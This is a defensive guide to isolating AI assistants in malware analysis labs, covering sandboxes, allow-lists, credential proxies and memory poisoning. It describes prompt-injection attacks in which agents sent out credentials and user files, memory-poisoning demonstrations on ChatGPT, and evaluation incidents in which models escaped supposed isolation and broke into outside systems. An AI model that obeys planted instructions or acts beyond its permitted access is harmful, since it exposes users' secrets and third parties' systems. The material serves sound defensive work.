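Some experienced users think strict limits reduce an assistant's usefulness too much. Willison has said he gets enormous value from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, though he worries about the risks. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than others. These customers chose auto mode themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway. The number of code changes is also a poor guide to the quality of a malware analysis. Still, an assistant plausibly gets more done when it doesn't have to wait for a person.

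Strict limits can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic says that one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks. Moderate limits that analysts leave on may protect them better than strict ones that they disable.

The strongest objection to limiting an assistant's tools for analysis is that having too few may make it easier to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easy to mislead about malware when it saw only extracts, but hard to mislead about code it could read in full. Taking away an assistant's decompiler for safety could therefore make its verdicts easier to steer.

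This is a reason to give the assistant broad access to reading tools rather than broad powers to act. Being able to read every function in a suspicious program lets the assistant check a false claim, and that access is of very little use to an attacker who hijacks the assistant. A tool that changes firewall rules does not improve the analysis.

Some investigations need more freedom than that. To find out what a program does after it unpacks itself, an assistant may have to write scripts, run the program repeatedly and change the test machine in ways nobody could list beforehand. Approving each step would be slow and, judging by Anthropic's experiment, not very safe. Willison responded to the auto mode results by looking for a productive way to run agents without any data or tools that could cause harm. An assistant could then have a full command line, as long as the machine contains nothing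 worth stealing and the team can delete it afterwards.

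## Where should the analysis run?

Malware analysts have long worked on disposable machines with nothing worth stealing on them. They built these machines to contain malware, but an AI assistant also has to be contained, and it poses different problems.

The lab needs one boundary around the malware sample and another around the assistant. The sample does its harm once someone runs it, but the assistant can do harm before then, because text planted in the sample may hijack the assistant when it reads the file. Most samples can run offline, at least at first, but an assistant that uses a hosted model must stay connected to it, so the assistant's boundary usually has to allow that connection.

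### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

The OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj compared ways to isolate an agent from its host, the computer it runs on, in a talk on 1 July 2026 reported by The Stack. Much depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and handles requests from every program. The table adds separate computers to his comparison.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | What an escape requires |
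|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Kernel, files and network | Often nothing, since the process already has the user's access |
| Container | Kernel | A flaw in the kernel or a careless setting |
| Container with gVisor | Kernel, behind a layer that intercepts many requests | A flaw in gVisor, then one in the host |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, through virtualisation software | A flaw in that software or its simulated devices |
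| Separate computer | Only the network and any drives people move between them | An attack over the network or an infected drive |

In a container, Linux hides the host's other processes, files and networks from a program and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so even a program that takes complete control of the virtual machine has to get through the virtualisation software to reach the host. Bhardwaj favoured microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines, but said they don't make escape impossible.

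A virtual machine is a better default than a container for malware analysis. In a container, the attacker's code can make requests directly to the host's kernel, and so could a hijacked agent with a command line.

Separate computers are mainly useful for malware that detects virtual machines and then hides what it does. O'Reilly's *Malware Labs* recommends keeping some available for such samples and using imaging software to restore the computers' disks afterwards.

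Convenience features can weaken any of these boundaries. Teaching slides from the University of the Pacific (2022) advise against sharing folders between a virtual machine and its host. They say malware is most likely to escape through human error, such as when someone with many windows open runs the sample on their own computer, and suggest giving the malware machine an ugly desktop background as a reminder. An agent connected to both machines could make the same mistake, and if it works through text commands, it wouldn't see the background. It is safer not to give the agent a tool for running commands on the analyst's computer.

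### Snapshots and disposable environments

A snapshot is a saved state of a virtual machine that an analyst can return to. No Starch Press' *Building an Anti-evasion Analysis Lab* recommends taking one before the malware runs and more at important points during the analysis. If the sample crashes the debugger, the analyst can go back to the last snapshot instead of starting again. After the case, the analyst returns the machine to its clean state. An analyst using a container can instead delete it and create a new one from the same image.

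Restoring a snapshot of the lab machine also removes anything a hijacked assistant changed there, including its own settings and notes. But if the assistant runs on the analyst's workstation, resetting the lab doesn't undo those changes.

### Which connections stay open?

Virtual machines on a *host-only network* can reach each other and the host, but not the internet. On an *internal network*, they can reach only each other. TCM Security's *Host-only Safety & Internal Networks* describes the internal network as safer because the host's protection doesn't depend on its firewall.

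An assistant that uses a hosted model must be able to reach that model from either network. An *egress allow-list* limits the lab to approved outside addresses. For example, Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway* is a program that relays other tools' web traffic and refuses requests for unlisted addresses before opening a connection. The tools have to be configured to use the gateway, and malware can ignore that setting, so a firewall must also block every connection that bypasses the gateway.

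An allow-list controls where data goes but not what the data contains. NVIDIA warns in its documentation for an agent sandbox that if any program may contact an allowed address, an agent can use a general download tool or a Python script to send data there. It recommends tying each address to the specific programs that need it. The sandbox also checks each program's hash and refuses a replacement with the same name.

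The connection to the model provider is one of these allowed routes. Malware could contain its own access key for the same provider and send data to its author's account. A rule based only on the address couldn't distinguish this traffic from the assistant's. Allowing only the assistant's program to connect to that address would help, unless the attacker had hijacked the assistant.

Even an assistant that works as intended sends case material to the provider. Portland State University's course page *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code* stresses that samples never leave the analysis machine and that only text goes to the provider. But that text can include strings extracted from a sample, which can contain a victim's data. An assistant with a full command line could also send out the sample itself, because a command can encode a small program as text.

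A model run locally doesn't need an internet connection. Talos points out that it can run on a separate server with powerful graphics cards, while the malware tools stay on a more restricted machine. However, a local model may be less thorough. Using an old malware sample with about 37 functions, Talos compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model, with Devstral, a smaller model running on a desktop computer. When asked to work through the program from its starting point, Claude examined 13 functions in 18 minutes, while Devstral examined four in almost 23 minutes. Claude's three tasks cost $17.24 in total. Both models date from 2025, and the comparison used only one sample, so the gap may be quite different now.

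A *package mirror*, an internal server with copies of public software packages, is another possible route out. The mirror usually has its own internet connection, and any flaw in the mirror may give the lab access to that connection, even though the lab contacts only a company server. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents don't need such a service. They could ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the package in a folder that they can read but not change. For high-security tests, he also recommended a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A malware analyst can usually avoid the problem by installing the lab's tools before taking the clean snapshot.

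### Isolation that nobody had tested

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that the environments where they tested their models' hacking skills were less isolated than they had believed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until late July.

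Anthropic says that checking every internet access path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. For a direct connection, the check can be as simple as trying to open an outside web page from each machine. The false statement in the prompts also led the models to treat real systems as part of the simulation. An analysis assistant's prompt should therefore describe the network that tests have confirmed, rather than the one the team intended to build.

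In OpenAI's case, the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they shared an internal package repository. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that this repository wasn't designed to keep its users separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that models got around the isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face.

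Someone could have shown that the agents weren't isolated from one another by leaving a harmless marker in the repository from one sandbox and looking for it from another. The same test is useful in a malware lab where cases for different clients share a mirror or an output folder.

There were also warnings that the internet boundary had failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a security test but advised that the run didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An alert is more likely to help if the team has already decided who will stop the analysis and disconnect the lab.

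These incidents are weak evidence of how often an analysis assistant would try to leave its lab, because the companies had asked capable models to attack systems and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. But the incidents do show that even well-funded AI companies can be wrong about whether their test environments are isolated, so a security team has good reason to test its own lab regularly.

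### Should the agent run inside the lab or outside it?

REMnux is a Linux toolkit with more than 200 malware analysis tools, and its MCP server lets an agent operate them. The agent and the server can both run on REMnux, or both can run on the analyst's workstation and send commands to REMnux. The server can also run on REMnux while the agent connects to it over the network from the workstation.

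In September 2026, Lenny Zeltser, who created REMnux, advised running the agent inside the lab because a sample may contain text meant to hijack it. A hijacked agent would then be on a machine that has little to steal and that the analyst will soon reset. But unless the model runs locally, the machine needs a connection to the model's provider. It also usually contains the agent's access key for that provider, which hostile code on the machine could steal.

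If the agent runs on the workstation, REMnux doesn't need the internet, but a hijacked agent may be able to reach the analyst's files and accounts. REMnux's documentation describes a small chance that malicious tool output could influence an agent in this arrangement. Planted text reaches the model wherever the agent runs, so the placement mainly affects what a hijacked agent can damage.

| Arrangement | Does REMnux need the internet? | What a hijacked agent could reach | Other exposure |
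|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and server on REMnux | Yes, unless the model is local | REMnux and its allowed connections | The provider key is on the analysis machine |
| Agent and server on the workstation | No | The workstation, through the agent's own tools or the server's file transfers | The server handles filenames that come from the lab |
| Agent on the workstation, server on REMnux | No | The workstation, through the agent's own tools | Others on the network could read the access token if the connection isn't encrypted |

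When the agent runs outside the lab, the program that connects it to the lab is part of the boundary. For example, the guide to the REMnux server explains that when the server runs on the workstation, its upload tool can by default read any file the analyst's account can read, and its download tool can write to any folder the account can write to. A hijacked agent could use these tools to copy a private key into the lab or place a harmful file on the workstation. Teams that run the server this way should turn on the optional setting that limits both tools to one folder.

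The second example is a flaw in the server's own code, which its developers fixed in version 0.1.73. A specially constructed filename from the lab could make the server run a command on a Windows workstation, even if the agent had no command line there.

The REMnux server also lets the agent run almost any command on REMnux, blocking only a few destructive ones, such as wiping the whole disk. The guide explains that the security boundary is the disposable machine, not the server's own guards. Such broad access is reasonable on a machine that the team can delete. An outside agent that only has to read code should have a more limited server, without general commands or file transfers.

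The agent can also run in the lab on a separate machine from the sample. Zeltser's lab design, which *Articles on REMnux* summarises, has two virtual machines on a host-only network and one allow-listed path out. Running a Windows sample on one and the agent on the other keeps the provider key off the infected machine. The sample could still attack the agent's machine over their shared network, so a firewall should block connections from the Windows machine except to services the analyst deliberately provides.

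Teams that can't allow any internet connection from the lab could put the agent on a third virtual machine outside the lab, with no personal files and only a narrow interface to the analysis tools. This takes more work to maintain, but a hijacked agent wouldn't have access to the workstation's files or a full command line in the lab.

### One session from start to finish

In this invented case, an employee has received a Windows program by email, and an analyst wants to know what it does. The lab has two virtual machines. The REMnux machine runs the agent and its tool server, and the Windows machine is switched off.

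**Testing the lab.** The analyst restores both machines to their clean snapshots. A script on each machine then tries to contact an address that isn't on the allow-list and to look up an outside domain name, since name lookups can carry data too. These attempts should fail, except for any lookup the model connection needs. REMnux should be able to reach the provider, but Windows should not. The analyst switches the Windows machine off again after the test.

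**Intake.** The analyst copies the program into REMnux's sample folder and compares its hash with that of the original attachment. The filename should be neutral, because a model may treat a malware family's name in it as a finding. The request to the agent should also be neutral. Talos didn't tell its models that the file was malicious, because saying so had led the model to assume that every function was malicious.

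**Reading without execution.** The agent asks the server to analyse the file, and the server identifies the file type and runs suitable tools. Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* gives a figure of about 16 tools for a Windows program at the standard setting. The Windows machine stays off, so the agent can't start the sample there. A Linux sample needs more care, because an agent with a full command line could run it on REMnux itself.

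The server separates capabilities that appear in the program's code from those suggested only by its text or other data. It can also check whether any code refers to a particular string. This may help expose false product descriptions like the ones Choi and colleagues put in parts of their test files that never run. An attacker could get around the check by adding code that refers to the description.

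The agent also has to report which tools failed. The server marks a tool's result as "clean" only if it could interpret the output and found nothing, and it has separate labels for errors, timeouts and output it couldn't interpret. Older versions also used "clean" for output they hadn't interpreted, which an assistant could easily mistake for evidence that the file was harmless.

**Approved execution.** The agent asks to run the sample, giving the file's hash, the machine, the time limit and the network settings. The analyst reads the request and approves it, then starts the Windows machine, copies the sample to it and takes another snapshot. The first run has no network access, as the University of the Pacific's slides suggest. Monitoring software records what the program does, and the agent reads the record afterwards.

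The REMnux server stops its own commands after five minutes by default. If the analyst uses a similar limit for the sample, malware that waits ten minutes before acting will seem to do nothing. The analyst should report how long the sample ran and under what conditions, rather than call it inactive. The analyst can also restore the snapshot and run the sample for longer, or use a physical computer if the sample seems to detect the virtual machine.

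**Export.** REMnux includes a report template that works offline. It helps the agent write for a human reader but doesn't restrict what the report can contain. If other software will use the results, the team needs a stricter format with the hash of the analysed file, a verdict from a fixed list, the evidence for each finding and any tools that failed. The analyst fetches the report from the lab, and a program outside the lab checks it and rejects any extra fields.

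Lookups in outside databases come after the export. The REMnux server's guidance recommends searching for the file's hash first, because uploading a confidential sample to a public scanner would disclose it. Contacting the attacker's server could also reveal that someone is investigating.

**Destruction.** The analyst saves the agent's transcript and the network logs outside the lab, then checks the logs for connections that the allow-list should have blocked. Next, they delete both machines or restore them to their clean snapshots. The REMnux server never deletes saved tool output automatically, so if the output folder is on the host, the analyst has to clear it separately. Even after the lab is deleted, the model provider may still have the text that the agent sent. REMnux's documentation advises against using free or default models for real cases because their providers might train on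 the data.

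## How should credentials be kept apart?

The access key for the model's provider may be the only thing worth stealing on a disposable lab machine. An assistant on an analyst's everyday computer can usually reach many more *credentials* (the passwords, keys and tokens that identify who is making a request to a service). The analyst doesn't have to hand them over because, as NVIDIA points out, an agent that runs commands on a computer has the same permissions as the person signed in.

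### Where the unintended secrets come from

Many programs read their keys from environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. If an analyst sets a cloud key this way in a terminal and then starts an assistant there, the commands the assistant runs normally receive the key too.

Other programs keep credentials in files. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists ten kinds of file to exclude or clean before giving an agent even read-only access to a folder. Telling Git, the standard version-control tool, to ignore a file doesn't hide it from the agent. Programmers often keep passwords in .env files. Docker's *Isolation layers*, part of the manual for a sandbox product, warns that an agent can read these files even in the mode that protects a repository from changes.

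An assistant can also use command-line tools that the analyst has already logged in to. GitHub's tool, for instance, has a command that prints its current access token. Browsers store session cookies, and someone who copies them may be able to get into an account without the password. An assistant that operates the browser doesn't need to copy them, because the browser is already logged in.

Switching on a sandbox doesn't necessarily hide credentials. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox limits where commands can write, but by default they can read almost the whole computer, including the files with Amazon cloud keys and the SSH keys used to log in to other machines.

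A team can't rely on the model to leave credential files alone. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, which the employee ran in Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps along with instructions to read the employee's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. It had little reason to distrust the instructions because they arrived as the user's own words.

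### A key that leaked before the model read anything

The best-documented case of a repository exposing an assistant's key didn't require the attacker to mislead a model. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they found for Check Point in how Claude Code handled project settings. These settings are files in a repository that configure the tool for everyone working on that repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change them.

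Two of the flaws let a repository run commands on the computer of whoever opened it. The third exposed the provider key. A hostile repository could change the setting that controls where Claude Code sends its model requests and direct them to the attacker's server. Claude Code sent its first requests before the user had said whether they trusted the folder, and every request contained the full key.

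A thief could use the key to reach stored files as well as to run up a bill. Anthropic's customers can group their keys into a workspace, and all the keys in a workspace share its stored files. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key gave access to files that colleagues had uploaded, despite a restriction on downloading them. The thief could also delete files or add false ones.

Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated the flaws themselves and report no real victims. They told Anthropic about the key leak on 28 October 2025, and their timeline dates the fix to 28 December. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists Claude Code versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable. Claude Code now sends no requests until the user agrees to trust the folder.

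The fix protects a user who declines, but an analyst who wants the assistant to examine a hostile repository may well agree, and the repository's settings could then take effect. Donenfeld and Vanunu advise inspecting the folders that configure development tools before opening a project. If the repository is already suspect, it is safer to move those folders out of the working copy and give the assistant renamed copies to read as evidence.

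Other coding assistants have had similar problems. Huang and colleagues cite reports of attackers stealing .env files and provider keys through Cline.

### Separate accounts, clean environments and short-lived tokens

The simplest remedy is a separate account for analysis. On the computer, this means a user account without the analyst's files, browser profile or logged-in tools. The assistant also needs its own accounts with outside services, including a provider workspace that no other project uses. This doesn't prevent theft, but someone who steals the workspace's key can reach only the analysis team's files.

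The next step is to keep secrets out of the assistant's environment. According to the programming blog Arrange Act Assert, Claude Code has had a setting since version 2.1.187 that blocks sandboxed commands from reading listed credential files and removes listed environment variables before each command runs. This protects only the secrets that someone remembered to list. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's separate tool for reading files needs its own rule. Starting with an empty machine and copying in only the target is more reliable.

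Some tasks, such as fetching a private repository, still need a credential. The team can issue a read-only token that works only for that repository and expires when the task should be finished. In Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork, the virtual machine receives a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

A token's narrow scope probably matters more than its short life, since a hijacked agent can misuse a token within seconds. Beretta and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a developer had given an agent access to all their GitHub repositories. Text planted in a public repository led the agent to copy private data into a proposed change that anyone could read. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this, however long it lasted.

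Expiry dates on credentials help mainly with leaks that nobody notices or acts on. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked*, which summarises a report by the security company GitGuardian, says that 64% of secrets first leaked in 2022 still worked in 2025.

### Following one request through a credential proxy

The strongest remedy is to keep the real credential out of the sandbox altogether. A *credential proxy* is a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential to approved requests on their way out. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one that runs on the host. Suppose an agent in the lab has just read a function from a suspicious program, and the harness needs to send the text to a hosted model:

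1. The harness addresses a request to the provider and puts a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed", where the key belongs.
2. The proxy intercepts the request and decrypts it. This works because the team has set up the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate.
3. The proxy checks that its rules allow the address and looks for a credential assigned to it. It refuses a request to any other address.
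4. It fetches the real key from the host's keychain, the operating system's store for secrets, and overwrites the placeholder.
5. It encrypts the request again and sends it to the provider, which sees an ordinary request with a valid key.
6. It passes the provider's reply back to the harness.

If planted text leads the agent to search the sandbox for keys, the agent finds only the placeholder. In a test that DZone published, a user searched the environment of a Docker sandbox and found no key, although the agent was making authenticated requests throughout the session.

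The proxy would also have limited the attack that Donenfeld and Vanunu found. The redirected request would have contained only the placeholder, and the proxy would have refused to send it to the attacker's address. The attack redirected requests by changing a setting that Anthropic recommends as a simple way to send Claude Code's model requests through a proxy.

Services sometimes repeat a credential in their reply, for example in an error message. Docker's proxy searches replies for user-defined secrets and masks any copy it recognises, including some encoded forms. Docker warns that the proxy can miss some copies, such as when a service splits a secret across several fields.

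### What a hijacked assistant could still do

An attacker who hijacks the assistant may still be able to use a key they can't copy, because the proxy adds the key to any request that fits its rules, whoever prompted the request. If the rules check only the address, a hijacked assistant could spend the team's credit with the provider or delete files in its workspace. The Invariant Labs attack could also succeed through such a proxy, because reading the private data and publishing it both involve requests to GitHub.

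Stricter proxies examine what a request would do. In the online version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains only a limited Git credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a proxy checks the request before attaching the real token, for example to confirm that the agent is sending changes only to the permitted branch. A malware lab could similarly let the assistant send prompts to its model but refuse requests to manage stored files.

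Address rules also fail when an attacker supplies their own key for the same provider, as described earlier for malware. Outside researchers used this method against Claude Cowork by putting hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic key in a file in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's own token. A similar product from NVIDIA removes any credential the sandbox supplies for model requests and adds the real one outside the sandbox, but credentials for other services still reach the sandbox as environment variables.

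Docker's sandbox by default gives programs access to the host's SSH agent, a helper program (unrelated to AI agents) that uses SSH keys without revealing them. Docker notes that any process in the sandbox can use the agent to log in to other systems or sign data. A lab for hostile files should have this feature switched off.

The proxy can become the weak point because it can read the traffic and has access to every key. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up in its products while its own network proxy failed. A security team is therefore probably better off configuring a widely used proxy than writing one.

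### Other people's credentials in the target

The target may contain other people's credentials. Malware that steals passwords leaves files full of them, and a login record may include passwords that people typed into the username field by mistake. A malicious program may also contain the key its author uses to collect stolen data.

Sending credentials to a hosted model would disclose them to another company without their owners' permission. Before any text leaves the lab, ordinary software should replace each secret with a label such as SECRET_1 and keep the list of originals in the lab. The same secret should always get the same label, so the model can still recognise when two files use the same key. The label shouldn't be a plain hash of the secret, because anyone who sees the hash of a weak password can hash guesses until one matches.

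The proxy is a better place to mask credentials than the original files, because it handles the full text of each request to the model. Malware often encrypts its settings, so a key may become readable only after the agent has unpacked the program, too late for masking done at the start. The proxy will still miss some secrets. Many provider keys have a recognisable format, but an ordinary password can look like any other word, and malware can encode or split a key in ways the proxy doesn't detect. For material known to be full of passwords, a model on the team's own machines is safer.

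The assistant must never test whether a credential works, even if the account belongs to the attacker. Logging in would mean entering someone else's account without permission, which is a crime in many countries. It could also alert the attacker and add a misleading entry to the victim's login records. An assistant might try logging in to confirm a finding, so the prompt should forbid it.

The prompt and the masking can't enforce this rule on their own. An agent with a command line can write a script that reads a password from a file and uses it without the password appearing in the model's context. The controls on the lab's outgoing connections therefore have to block the attempt, and the proxy has to reject any credential it didn't issue. Some programs that search for leaked keys contact the service each key belongs to and check whether the key is still valid, so the team should switch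 that feature off.

The owners of stolen credentials need to know, even if the theft looks old, because many leaked secrets keep working for years. A person should send the warning, using contact details from an independent source, because an attacker may have planted a false address in the target. The message should say what kind of credential it is and where and when the team found it, but shouldn't repeat the whole secret. If there are thousands of victims, the services that issued the credentials can often cancel them faster than the team can trace each owner. Those services can also shut down an attacker's account.

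### Replacing keys after a suspected hijack

*Rotation* means issuing a new credential and cancelling the old one. A team should rotate every key if it finds an unexplained tool call, an unexpected connection or unfamiliar activity on the provider account. A planted instruction in a file isn't enough reason, since the assistant may have ignored it. To rotate the keys, the team should stop the assistant, disconnect the lab and change the keys from a different computer, so that an attacker can't collect the new ones.

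Without a proxy, the team should replace every credential the assistant could reach, even if there is no record of the assistant reading it. Logs may not show whether a credential was exposed, because, as Anthropic points out, when planted text steers an agent into sending data out, the log just shows a successful, authorised request. With a proxy, the team should cancel the session's token immediately, because the real keys should never have entered the sandbox. Replacing those keys as well is a sensible precaution if a service may have repeated one in a reply.

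The old credential keeps working until the service that issued it cancels it, even after a team puts a new key in the proxy's store. The proxy may also not use the new key straight away. When Docker's proxy fetches a service key from an outside password manager, it keeps a copy for 55 minutes by default. A key stored for one sandbox also takes precedence over the general key, so a team that replaces only the general key may leave the old one in use.

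The team also has to check what the hijacker did before the key stopped working. If the hijacker had a provider key, the team has to check the workspace for unexpected charges and for missing, altered or unfamiliar files. If the hijacker had access to GitHub or an SSH agent, the team has to review every change and signature made during the session.

Before anyone uses the new key, the analyst should restore the lab's clean snapshot and check any folder the lab shared with another computer. A hijacked agent with write access could have left project settings there that run commands when someone next opens the folder. It could also have left Git hooks, which are scripts that run during actions such as saving a change. Docker warns that these hooks don't show up in Git's usual list of changes, so the analyst has to look for them separately. If a hook remains on a computer that holds the new key,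 the attacker may get that key too.

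## Should the assistant remember anything between cases?

Restoring the lab's snapshot removes anything the assistant wrote on the lab machines, but many assistants also keep notes elsewhere. In the invented break-in from earlier, the intruder claimed in the browser-name field that the traffic was an approved test. Suppose the assistant believed this and saved a note that the sender's address belongs to approved testers. A month later, the intruder returns from the same address, and another analyst gives the assistant the new log, which contains no planted text for a detector to find. The assistant reads its old note and reports the traffic as another approved test.

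*Memory poisoning* is an attack that puts false or harmful text into an assistant's persistent memory. One successful attack can affect every later case in which the assistant recalls that text, whereas an assistant without memory would have to be misled again in each case. When the assistant recalls the text, the hostile file is no longer in view, and the text looks like the assistant's own conclusion.

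### What counts as memory?

An analysis team may have several kinds of persistent memory, including some that no product calls by that name:

- Saved user memories are short facts that a chat product stores about its user and adds to later conversations.
- Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, tell an agent how to work in a folder. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents that loaded their instruction files at every turn and could also edit them.
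- Case-note databases become memory when the assistant can both add notes and search them.
- Caches of tool output, summaries or unpacked files can carry an error from one case into the next.
- Shared folders let one agent's text reach another, and OpenAI's test agents even built themselves a message board.

A team can find these stores by checking each place the assistant can write to and seeing whether any model will read it later.

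### Write, survive, recall

A poisoned note has to pass through three stages before it does any harm.

First, the assistant has to save the planted text to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this happens. The text may tell the agent to save something. It may look important to an agent with a standing rule to save important facts. It may end up in the summary that a harness makes when a session grows too long, which an attacker can make more likely by repeating the claim. Finally, an agent that turns completed tasks into reusable procedures may include a step the attacker added. Only the first way requires giving the agent an instruction, so a rule against obeying the target doesn't cover the other three.

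Next, the text has to survive while the memory system shortens, merges and rewrites its notes. Rewriting can destroy an attack or make it worse. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with payment instructions valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the instructions without the date, a temporary arrangement becomes a permanent rule. Similarly, the memory system can shorten "the sender claims this is a test" to "this is a test".

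Finally, a later session has to recall the note. Some harnesses load the whole memory at the start of each session, while others search for notes that resemble the current question. An attacker can word the text to resemble questions that users are likely to ask. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that a memory manager retrieved 94 to 98% of poisoned notes when an agent's task was related to them, and 13 to 18% when it wasn't. In security work, the related task is often analysing the same attacker's next intrusion, when the attacker most wants the note to appear.

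The first and last stages of an attack on the assistant's memory may be weeks apart. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a detector that examines a single turn can't cover both.

### From ChatGPT's memory to shared case notes

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated all three stages on ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. According to his post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on the blog Embrace The Red, the user only had to ask ChatGPT about a web page that contained his planted text. The text led ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory, and every new conversation then included that instruction. Following it, ChatGPT added an invisible image to its replies, with the user's messages in the image's address. When the app loaded the image, it sent the messages to Rehberger's server.

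Rehberger had reported the false memories to OpenAI in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security flaw. He sent the full demonstration of data theft in June. In September, OpenAI released a version of the app that blocked the leak through images. The fix didn't stop web pages from writing to memory, so a planted falsehood could still affect later answers. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later test in which the security company used a shared file to put instructions into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each of the user's questions.

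Two academic attacks make different assumptions about the attacker's access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker can insert entries directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base. In MINJA (2025), the attacker can only talk to the agent, and leads it to carry out a harmful plan and save the plan as a useful example. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra consider both assumptions impractical for a personal assistant, because the attacker would need access to the user's account or memory. Both assumptions are more realistic for a case database that several teams or customers share, where one compromised account could add notes that every other user's assistant reads.

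### How often poisoned notes take effect

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked a single piece of planted text through five memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, carried out a series of office, travel or banking tasks, each in a new session. The researchers added the text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They repeated the test with text that another model had tuned for each memory system. They did 93 runs for each combination of memory system and kind of text.

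| Memory system | Saved | Recalled in later tasks | Took effect at least once later | The same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |

Graphiti saved the planted text almost every time but retrieved it much less often. Its memory search returns short facts about how things are related, and these can leave out the planted text even though the full record contains it. With 93 runs, the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, so tuning may have made no real difference to Graphiti's results.

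With tuned text in Mem0, the agent did what the attacker wanted in about 10% of first sessions, but in 40% of runs it did so at least once in a later session. An analyst who saw the assistant handle the hostile file correctly would therefore have had little reason to trust its notes.

A fuller memory weakens the attack but doesn't reliably stop it. In longer runs that began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, the text still took effect in 45% of runs with Memora, but in none with Letta.

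How an agent saves and recalls notes can matter even when the model stays the same. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. OpenClaw saved planted text in 34% of cases, and the saved text affected a later session 17% of the time. The figures for HERMES were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls the search tool.

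Models differ too, especially in what they save. In the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, documents contained text meant to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. When the memory was meant to influence later actions, GPT-5.5 saved it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. But when the researchers planted such memories themselves and gave the agents related tasks, Claude acted on a recalled memory 60% of the time, and the other five models did so 79 to 89% of the time. So a model that usually rejects planted text in a document may still accept the same claim once it is in memory.

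Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and it planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the attack works on real products but doesn't show how often it would succeed in general.

None of these experiments tested an assistant that analyses malware, and many used agents that save almost everything they read. An analysis team with stricter rules could do much better.

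### Why screening the notes isn't enough

A filter can check each note before the assistant saves it, but a false fact is as hard to recognise in a note as in a file. Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to look for injections in the emails they had used to poison memory. It flagged 85% of the emails that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. The filter tested in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) blocked none of 360 false memories.

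Torres and colleagues had more success with their own system, AM-Sentry. In its strictest version, a model scores each proposed note on seven points, including how trustworthy its source is and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Ordinary software combines the scores, and a second model looks for signs that planted text misled the first. This version let through an average of 15% of poisoned notes with three of the four models tested, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When notes were also checked at recall, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time with the three models and 20% with Llama. The agents remained about as useful as before.

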